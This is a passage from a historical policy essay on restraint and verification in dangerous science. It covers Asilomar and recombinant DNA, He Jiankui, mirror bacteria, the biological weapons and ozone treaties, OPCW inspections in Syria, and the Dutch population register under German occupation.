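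From 1980, the NIH instead offered companies a voluntary scheme under which they could register experiments and have their safety committees checked. Talbot counted 51 companies that had registered their committees by 1983. Some also asked for permission to exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit to produce insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Talbot does not say how many companies stayed out, so we cannot tell from his count what share of the industry cooperated.

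Local government went further than Congress. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the problem. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Several other towns and two states also made the guidelines mandatory. In Cambridge, people who bore some of the risk and had no stake in the research could have stopped it. They reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that outside control did not have to lead to panic or prohibition.

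The Asilomar statement dealt with accidents and did not mention biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was secretly building up a weapons programme in those years. It also left out wider ethical questions. *A Controversy On Tape* lists two that were already being discussed: whether scientists should move genes between species at all, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of human beings. Containment levels don't address either question or protect against an attacker who wants the organism to escape.

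### Did restraint work, or was there no danger?

The NIH's advisory committee began drafting revisions to the rules within a year. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Revised guidelines in December 1978 lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous. They also included a procedure for further changes, which the NIH used about every three months. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of strains with recombinant DNA, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated any hazard.

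Many people count this as a success for self-government. *Pathogen Security* argues that because scientists acted early, they avoided restrictive legislation and kept guidelines that could change with the evidence. One reason to accept this view is that the researchers gave up experiments at the start, when they knew least about the danger, and relaxed the rules only after holding workshops and inviting public comment. A statute passed in 1976 might have kept the original containment levels in force for much longer.

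The other interpretation is that the experiments were never very dangerous, so the restraint had little to prevent. If a harmless bacterium escapes from a careless laboratory, the public sees the same result as if every laboratory had been careful. On this reading, *L* in the earlier formula was close to zero for most of these experiments, and we can learn almost nothing from their good safety record about *e*, the share of the loss that the precautions would have prevented.

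This seems right about the safety record, but scientists' willingness to stop is separate evidence. They did not know in 1974 that the risk was small, and they stopped anyway. But this was a fairly easy test. The full pause lasted about seven months and covered only certain experiments, and the people who called for it led a small field.

Their motives were also mixed. Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*. Their concern for safety could still be sincere, but the best case for good intentions took place under the threat of legislation, which gave scientists a selfish reason to behave well. Hume recommended just such an arrangement in his maxim. The history therefore supports the modest claim that conscientious experts can pause dangerous research while others build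 stronger safeguards, but it gives little support to relying on those experts indefinitely.

### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

Gene editing revived one of the questions that Asilomar had left aside. By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place, and a change made in an embryo can pass to later generations. Some of the scientists who had called for the 1970s pause, including David Baltimore, urged their colleagues not to edit embryos that would become children. An international summit that year declared it irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

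In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, he said, to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists pointed out that safer ways to prevent infection already existed, and that his own data suggested the edits had not worked as intended.

Chinese ministry rules from 2003 already prohibited genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction, but carried no clear criminal penalty. The project was also less secret than it first appeared. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was present when participants gave consent. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email months before the birth and objected. Other American scientists had heard about the plan and advised against it. None of them raised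 the alarm publicly, and they had no obvious body to report it to.

Punishment came only afterwards. The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, and provincial investigators accused him of forging an ethics approval. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. By then a third edited child had been born. China later amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos.

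The professional consensus probably restrained many people, but it needed to restrain everyone. Suppose each person able to do a forbidden experiment has an independent 0.1 percent chance of doing it. The chance that at least one person does it is about 10 percent in a group of 100 and 63 percent in a group of 1,000, even though the individuals are equally trustworthy. These numbers are invented, and colleagues do influence one another, but the example shows why restraint that works in a small field can fail as the field grows. The 2003 rules had no force when they mattered, because nobody with the power to stop the project was checking.

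### Mirror bacteria

In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Its programme included biological weapons, which the original conference had left out, as well as artificial intelligence and synthetic cells. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force only a month after the first Asilomar conference. Individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the treaty.

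In December 2024, two months before the anniversary, a group of scientists made a new call for restraint, warning in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and organisms nearly always use only one of the two. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without limit.

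Some of those who signed the warning had wanted to build mirror life themselves. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They now believe such research should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories think nobody is currently trying to create mirror bacteria. Adamala and Glass's change of position is good evidence of sincerity, perhaps better than in 1974, because they are giving up a goal with no date for resuming it. For the field as a whole, the sacrifice is relatively small. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, argues that mirror organisms offer hardly any benefit beyond the achievement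 of making one. The useful products, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, need only mirror molecules.

Asilomar's method of starting cautiously and learning from experience may not work for mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that there would be few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It also argues that some scientists may go ahead despite the warnings, because they reject the evidence or believe they can control the organism. It therefore recommends monitoring, verification and early cooperation between the United States and China. The danger remains uncertain. The Straits Times commentary calls many of the predictions extrapolations, and the most serious ones could not be confirmed without creating the organism.

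Scientists also disagree about which research to restrict. The steps towards a mirror bacterium are largely the same ones that produce useful mirror molecules, so a ban that starts too early in the process would block medical research, and one that starts too late might leave only a short final step to the bacterium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders could prepare the way for stronger action by governments. Events in the 1970s roughly followed this sequence, except that a national law was never passed.

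Official bodies have relied mainly on advice and funding restrictions. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, but no binding international ban exists. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms under a wider policy on dangerous biological research. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed work falls under the policy. A review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work falls outside it, and a researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. These checks are stronger than those of 1976, but they have much the same gap. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts. According to the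 policy itself, stopping such research throughout the United States would require a new statute.

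## Two treaties: the bans on biological weapons and on ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974, while American biologists were pausing some recombinant DNA experiments, the Soviet Union was building up a programme to use the same technique in weapons. It had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They backed it with trade restrictions, money and scientific panels, and independent researchers could measure the chemicals in the air.

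The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons from the day it took effect. Members of the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. Verification, meaning checks by an outside party that a rule is being kept, seems to explain some of this difference, but part of it may be because replacing refrigerants is easier than disarming a superpower.

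### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon announced in November 1969, before the treaty existed, that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had also disarmed, proposed a treaty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site verification. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971, then negotiated a final text with the United States that left out both provisions.

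The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. It defines them by purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the arms-control analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that relevant materials are illegal unless a country holds them for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. The ban therefore covers germs that nobody has yet discovered. Compliance is also hard to check, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, and an inspector would have to work out which its owner intended.

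A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, so the treaty was unenforceable, at least against the Soviet Union.

### The Soviet programme

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. The treaty came into force in March 1975, and the programme violated it from then on. The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the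 means of delivering them, though its bombers could not have reached most of the United States.

Nobody outside the leadership knows for certain why it took this decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that the documents from the time are still secret, and that the Biopreparat scientists who later talked had not been senior enough to learn the reasons. He identifies the weakness of Soviet biology as one influence. Scientists who wanted genetic engineering in their country presented it as a military need, because that was how to get support. Their professional interests therefore favoured weapons work, unlike those of the biologists at Asilomar, which had favoured restraint.

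After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that American deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He describes how, after November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House found out in 1971 and stopped the operation before the treaty was signed. The operation also shows that, without inspectors, a country that really had disarmed could not have proved it.

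The weakness of the complaints procedure became clear in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No outsider had a right to investigate. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reached the city in 1992 and reported in *Science* two years later that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

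Western governments learned the scale of the programme from the director of one of its main laboratories, who defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the violations began. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg cites Politburo documents that prove Gorbachev knew about it, though his military officials also habitually lied to him.

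In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted to an offensive programme and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who ran it, but the officers kept their jobs. That September, the United States and Britain stated that the work was still going on. Yeltsin relied on people who opposed his order to carry it out, and Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin soon lost interest.

Russia then agreed to let American and British visitors into the defence ministry's biological facilities. From 1993 to 1996 negotiators tried to settle the terms but failed, and Leitenberg blames the Russian side. American and European aid programmes had more success. They paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave foreigners access to the sites and assurance about what went on there. The three main military laboratories took no part and were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote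 in 2014.

The British draft might not have prevented all this. Soviet leaders rejected on-site inspection in other arms talks until the mid-1980s, so they would probably have refused to sign, and the alternative in 1972 may have been no treaty. Inspectors might also have missed weapons work hidden inside civilian institutes. Still, signing the treaty did not effectively limit a government that wanted to break it.

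The ban may still have restrained other countries. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. This is plausible, but the ban's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States had given them up without a treaty. The ban did at least give Western leaders a standard by which to accuse Moscow, and it forced the Soviet Union to spend decades hiding what it would otherwise have been free to do.

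### Half a century of trying to add verification

Member states began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, an international body would have visited some of them at random, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach. In July 2001 the United States withdrew its support, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. Both objections came from the difficulty of judging a facility's purpose. Inspectors cannot tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant without looking closely, and a close look may also reveal how the vaccine is made.

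The talks never resumed. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification as one of seven topics, and hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events (2025) reported that the December 2025 session closed without a final report. At the next session, in February 2026, delegates disagreed about whether every verification measure had to be legally binding and about the parts of the treaty that verification should cover.

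By the end of the August 2026 session, the negotiating states had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, up from about 75 percent in February, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure makes agreement look closer than it is, because all of the approval is provisional and no state is committed to any paragraph unless the group adopts the whole report. The chair had also set aside the hardest disputes, including how far future decisions should require consensus. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has announced that the last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

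If the draft is adopted in December, the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, would create another working group to discuss compliance and verification, but there would still be no inspections. Any system that came out of those talks would arrive more than half a century after the treaty.

The group moves slowly partly because it decides by consensus, which lets any member block a decision. CBW Events reported that most delegations supported the draft's general direction and that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, while the United States opposed particular passages. The group has also lost experience, which adds to the delay. Diplomats were carefully taught how scientific advice works before the 2022 conference, but by February 2026 routine changes of posting had left perhaps a handful of them in the talks.

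### What stood behind the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty also began with a weak text. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. A 1985 convention committed countries to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to cut CFCs. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, but at first it required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

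Members could tighten those limits quickly. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains that adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which countries must ratify, but adjusting the timetable for a chemical already listed takes effect automatically. In 1990 members replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. Because these were adjustments, no government could avoid them by failing to ratify.

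Panels of scientists and engineers advise the ozone treaty's members on which controls to tighten and how fast industry can adapt. More than 150 volunteer experts serve on the technical panel and its committees. If members cannot agree, the rules allow them to adjust a timetable by a two-thirds vote. As of July 2026 they had never voted on anything, so in practice the treaty runs on consensus, much as the biological weapons treaty does. The possibility of a vote may make a lone objector more willing to compromise, although there is no direct evidence of this.

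Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stop exporting to them, and later restrict goods such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the treaty worked because of these restrictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that converting its factories would cost a country 10 and losing the whole world market for these goods would cost it 30. If members make up a tenth of that market, staying out costs the country only 3, which is less than converting. Once they make up more than a third, staying out costs more. Each country that joins therefore gives the others a stronger financial reason to join, whatever they think about ozone.

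Poorer countries could fairly object that they had done little to cause the damage. The treaty let them increase their use of the chemicals for some years before cutting it. From 1990, richer members also covered the extra costs of compliance through the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays for new equipment and for the government offices that license imports and report figures, so countries that take the money also gain officials who monitor the chemicals.

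Members must report their production and consumption every year. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that 194 of 198 had submitted their figures for 2024 by the end of October 2025, and names the four that had not. A committee examines suspected breaches and recommends a response. The usual response is help or a formal request, but in November 2025 members suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in one class of chemicals. But at the same meeting, members failed to agree on who should sit on the committee, and they filled the seats only at a special meeting in July 2026.

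This system has a large gap because it relies on each government's own figures. A government can misreport, or it can honestly report zero while a factory it doesn't know about keeps operating.

### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam. The treaty ended its production worldwide in 2010, apart from minor exemptions, and reported production had been close to zero for some years before that. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably still making it.

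They worked this out from how slowly the gas was disappearing. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys roughly a fiftieth of all CFC-11 each year. In round numbers, if the air holds 5 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes should vanish in a year. If the measured total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, sources on the ground must have released the other 60,000. If the total later falls by only 25,000 tonnes a year, releases must have risen to 75,000. The calculation uses measurements of the air rather than government reports, so it includes gas released by secret factories.

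Some releases don't break the treaty, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades. But those leaks should decline, and Montzka's team found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. After allowing for changes in air movement, they calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. They could not rule out faster leaks from old products but thought new production more likely. Concentrations had also risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and other evidence suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

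The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, approached foam manufacturers in China that summer. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the gas using measurements from stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Each station recorded a spike when the wind brought polluted air. The researchers ran weather models backwards to estimate where that air had been and how much CFC-11 it had picked up. They found that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the source of the rest because few stations elsewhere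 are close enough to industrial regions.

Emissions then fell quickly. In 2021 Montzka's team reported that worldwide emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that eastern China's emissions were about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the earlier average. Chinese authorities had inspected foam makers and shut illegal producers after the discovery.

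The measurements that exposed the release came from ground stations, and illegal production had probably gone on for about five years before anyone published the evidence. The opinion columnist Fickling (2023), in *A 36-year-old treaty is slowing the Arctic meltdown*, wrote instead that satellites quickly identified the release and that it stopped. Exposure may not fully explain the fall in emissions. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals dropped a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production had begun to decline in 2017 or 2018. Some factories may therefore have stopped before the first paper appeared, perhaps because of China's wider campaign against pollution at the time.

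Even so, the episode is good evidence that verification matters. The trade restrictions were useless here because they apply to countries outside the treaty, and China was a member. China's reported figures did not show the breach. Scientists independent of the Chinese government found it, using research networks that were not part of the Protocol.

### Who pays to watch the air

Those networks still cover the world unevenly, and much of the long-term record depends on a few research agencies, particularly NOAA and NASA. In November 2025 the treaty's members gave its secretariat $100,000 for 2026 to continue assessing sites for new stations and prepare the next steps. They also asked the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for pilot projects. IISD (2026), a research institute that covers the negotiations, reported that possible pilot sites were still under discussion in July 2026.

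At that July meeting, European delegates asked why a map of emissions of halon 1301, a chemical used to put out fires on aircraft, showed only Europe. The technical committee replied that it had data only for Europe, and that better regional monitoring would let it locate sources elsewhere.

A second mismatch has already appeared, as measurements of the air imply larger emissions of HFC-23 than governments report. HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, doesn't harm ozone but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and members brought it and similar gases under the treaty with an amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes the discrepancy as among the more contentious items at that year's meeting. Members asked the expert panels for more analysis and invited countries with the relevant factories to explain voluntarily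 how they calculate their figures. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) still listed the gap among the treaty's problems a year later.

Money is also getting tighter. The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The technical panel estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million. That would be 28 percent less than the previous total and little more than half the panel's lowest estimate. However, the figure comes from a news report on a workshop in Hanoi and has the same digits as the previous total, so it could be a misprint. Some donors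 had already argued that the panel's scenarios were inflated and that the fund had not needed all it received last time. The secretariat has a separate budget, and its head warned in July that on current trends its reserves would fall below the required level by 2031, leaving it unable to do its work.

### Was verification the reason?

The two treaties differ in at least three ways unrelated to how well they were designed. Industry could replace CFCs at a tolerable price, and large producers such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. CFCs escape into the air, where instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect them. There was also no army that thought its country's survival depended on CFCs.

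Exemptions within the Montreal Protocol are a partial test of the first difference. Aircraft still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo compartments because manufacturers have not adopted a replacement. The technical committee expects aircraft now in production to need it for at least 50 more years, although supplies may run out around 2035. This suggests the treaty's mechanisms achieve much less where no substitute is ready.

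Substitutes made the ban affordable, but companies still needed a reason to obey it. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, has effective and safer alternatives for many purposes, but the treaty exempts its use to fumigate goods for quarantine and before shipment. The technical committee reports that those uses have not declined and that the amount of methyl bromide in the air has stopped falling. Chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products are also exempt, because negotiators expected this use to shrink and very little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 percent now escapes, compared with the 0.5 percent negotiators assumed, and at current rates this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The Chinese foam makers also had legal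 alternatives, but chose CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

The second difference is harder to overcome. Air monitoring worked because illegal foam makers released thousands of tonnes of a gas with almost no natural source. A well-run laboratory that grows anthrax releases nothing, and satellite photographs cannot show what is in its tanks. Verifying compliance with the biological treaty would therefore require inspectors inside buildings, which governments with military secrets resist. The success of the Montreal Protocol shows that outside checking can work when evidence leaves the site by itself, but it offers much less support for the claim that inspectors would have stopped the Soviet programme.

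### Inspectors in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, because it bans weapons that major armies owned and has inspectors. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Members must declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff inspect declared sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes against it, so one powerful state cannot block it alone the way it could in the Security Council.

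OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Armies accepted intrusive checks on weapons they once valued, though this was easier because they had lost interest in those weapons by the end of the Cold War. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded a short-notice inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and could invite one in return.

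Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors. By the middle of 2014, ships had taken the last of them out of the country for destruction, even though the civil war was still going on.

The declaration was false. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and its government kept amending its account when questioned. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A month after investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate in the Security Council. In 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation assign blame itself. Its investigators attributed several more attacks to Syrian forces,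 including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

The inspectors in Syria supplied evidence of the breach, often in detail, but nobody who received it was both able and willing to make the government give up what it had hidden. President Assad lost a vote in The Hague but kept his remaining chemical weapons. Inspectors gained wide access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. A few months later, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme, several times as many as his government had declared.

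## Population registers used for persecution in the 1940s

During the Second World War, German occupiers used the Dutch population register, the government's list of who lived where, to find Jews, and the American government used its census to help intern people of Japanese ancestry. The Germans gained control of the Dutch register through conquest, while the American government already held the census and lawfully withdrew its promise of confidentiality. A treaty can ban chemical weapons outright because armies build them to kill people, but banning population registers would make little sense because governments use them to run elections, collect taxes and control epidemics.

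### Jacob Lentz and the Dutch register

The Netherlands built an unusually complete population register in the 1930s. H. W. Methorst, who ran the country's statistics office, wrote in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and help social research. Germany invaded two years later. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how governments have misused population data, describes how quickly Jacob Lentz, the new head of the registration office, adapted Methorst's system. By early 1941 Lentz had created special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti.

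That January, the head of the German civil administration ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone is known to have refused (Croes, 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). In total, 160,820 people filled in the forms, and the Germans classed 140,001 of them as Jews, in most cases because they had three or more Jewish grandparents. Town halls copied the answers onto their own register cards and sent the forms to Lentz's office in The Hague. His staff made two copies of a separate card index of Jews, with help from 25 typists supplied by the Jewish Council, which the Germans had set up to pass on their orders. One copy went to the German agency that chose who would be sent to the transit camp at Westerbork. Trains began leaving Westerbork for the death camps in mid-July 1942.

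Lentz did more than follow orders. In August 1941 he wrote to local officials to ask for their cooperation, because missing forms had left him without an accurate count of Jews in each municipality. The letter, *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities in Neth*, is in the Bulmash Family Holocaust Collection. According to the collection's notes, his 1942 report led to maps that used dots to show how densely Jews lived in each district, and the SS used this material to draw up transport lists.

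Lentz also designed the identity card that everyone aged 15 or over had to have from April 1941. The Dutch government had rejected a compulsory card shortly before the invasion. Lentz's version had a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. Its special ink, glue and watermarked paper made it almost impossible to forge, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*. Even a near-perfect forgery failed if a policeman checked the number against the register. The only reliable method was to enter an invented person in the register and issue a genuine card, which required a civil servant willing to take the risk.

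Seltzer and Anderson considered why officials helped in several such cases, including those of Lentz in the Netherlands and the heads of the American census. Career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to matter more than ideology, patriotism or fear, although they warn that the cases may not be typical. If they are right, screening officials for extreme views would not have offered much protection, because an official who takes pride in a complete register can want to complete it under any government.

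### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

On the night of 27 March 1943, a resistance group led by the artist Willem Arondeus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam population registry disguised as policemen. They drugged the guards, heaped the cards on the floor and set off explosives. Firemen who sympathised with them are said to have soaked many of the cards that did not burn. By the usual estimate, the attack destroyed about 15 percent of the records. The Germans caught most of the group and executed a dozen of them that July, including Arondeus.

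The March 1943 attack on Amsterdam's population registry made some forged identity cards harder to check, so it probably helped people already living under false names. It could do much less for Jews not yet deported. Deportation trains had been running for eight months, and two copies of the separate index of Jews were held elsewhere. In April 1944, at the request of the Dutch resistance, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central identity-card records, killing about 60 people. Once an occupier controls a register, destroying it leads to deaths and may still leave copies.

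### How much difference the register made

During the occupation, the Germans and their helpers killed about 73 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40 percent of the 66,000 in Belgium and 25 percent of the 320,000 in France. The historian J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes reviews, attributed the difference mainly to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all the nearly complete register and the identity card. Belgium and France had weaker registers.

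Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes tested explanations of this kind by comparing places within the Netherlands. Many town halls had kept copies of the lists of Jewish residents they made for the German police. Croes and Tammes matched these lists against a memorial book of the dead to calculate survival rates for 306 municipalities, covering 126,619 people. A misspelt name or a wrong birth date could make a victim look like a survivor, and their overall survival rate of 29.6 percent is about 2.5 points too high. The differences between places are far larger than that error. The table compares some of the municipal rates with rates that Croes quotes for Belgian cities.

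| City or town | Share of Jews who survived |
|---|---|
| Winschoten (Netherlands) | 12% |
| Rotterdam (Netherlands) | 24% |
| Amsterdam (Netherlands) | 25% |
| The Hague (Netherlands) | 35% |
| Antwerp (Belgium) | 35% |
| Utrecht (Netherlands) | 46% |
| Enschede (Netherlands) | 52% |
| Brussels (Belgium) | 63% |

Every Dutch municipality registered Jews in the same way, so registration cannot explain why a Jew in Enschede was four times as likely to survive as one in Winschoten. It may still help explain the low national survival rate, because a practice common to every municipality could have lowered survival in all of them. Croes rejects this explanation, but compared only Dutch municipalities, none of which had a poor register.

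The Belgian figures are harder to reconcile with Blom's account. Jews in Antwerp survived at about the same rate as those in The Hague, even though Belgium's records were less thorough. Persecutors could evidently kill most of a city's Jews without a register as thorough as the Dutch one. But Amsterdam, where most of the people on the lists lived, only partly explains the low Dutch survival rate. Excluding the city raises the rate in Croes's data only to about 36 percent, still far below Belgium's 60 percent.

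Seltzer and Anderson report that Jewish refugees from Germany and other countries died at a lower rate in the Netherlands than Dutch Jews did, and that the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering. If so, being registered was itself dangerous. But this argument is weak, because Croes and Tammes found no national difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews. Only the small group with other nationalities survived at a higher rate across the country. German Jews did have a higher survival rate in Amsterdam, where some of them held posts on the Jewish Council and may have protected others.

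There are several rival explanations. The Netherlands had a German civil administration in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong, whereas the German army governed Belgium and the occupied part of France and was less willing to put effort into deportations. Police conduct also mattered. In the 47 Dutch municipalities with at least 100 Jews, survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German, judging by how many lost their jobs after the war. Having a pro-German mayor made no significant difference.

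Croes suggests that the hunt for people in hiding may help explain why a smaller share of Jews survived in the Netherlands than in Belgium. He cautiously estimates that about 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands, and the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. Between 25,000 and 30,000 hid in Belgium, where he estimates that at most 8,240 were caught. Bounty hunters account for part of the difference. A group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught more than 8,000 Jews in Amsterdam for payment, though not all of these had been hiding. In the province of Utrecht, where survival was high, a squad of Dutch detectives with little supervision did most of the searching and let many Jews go, sometimes for money.

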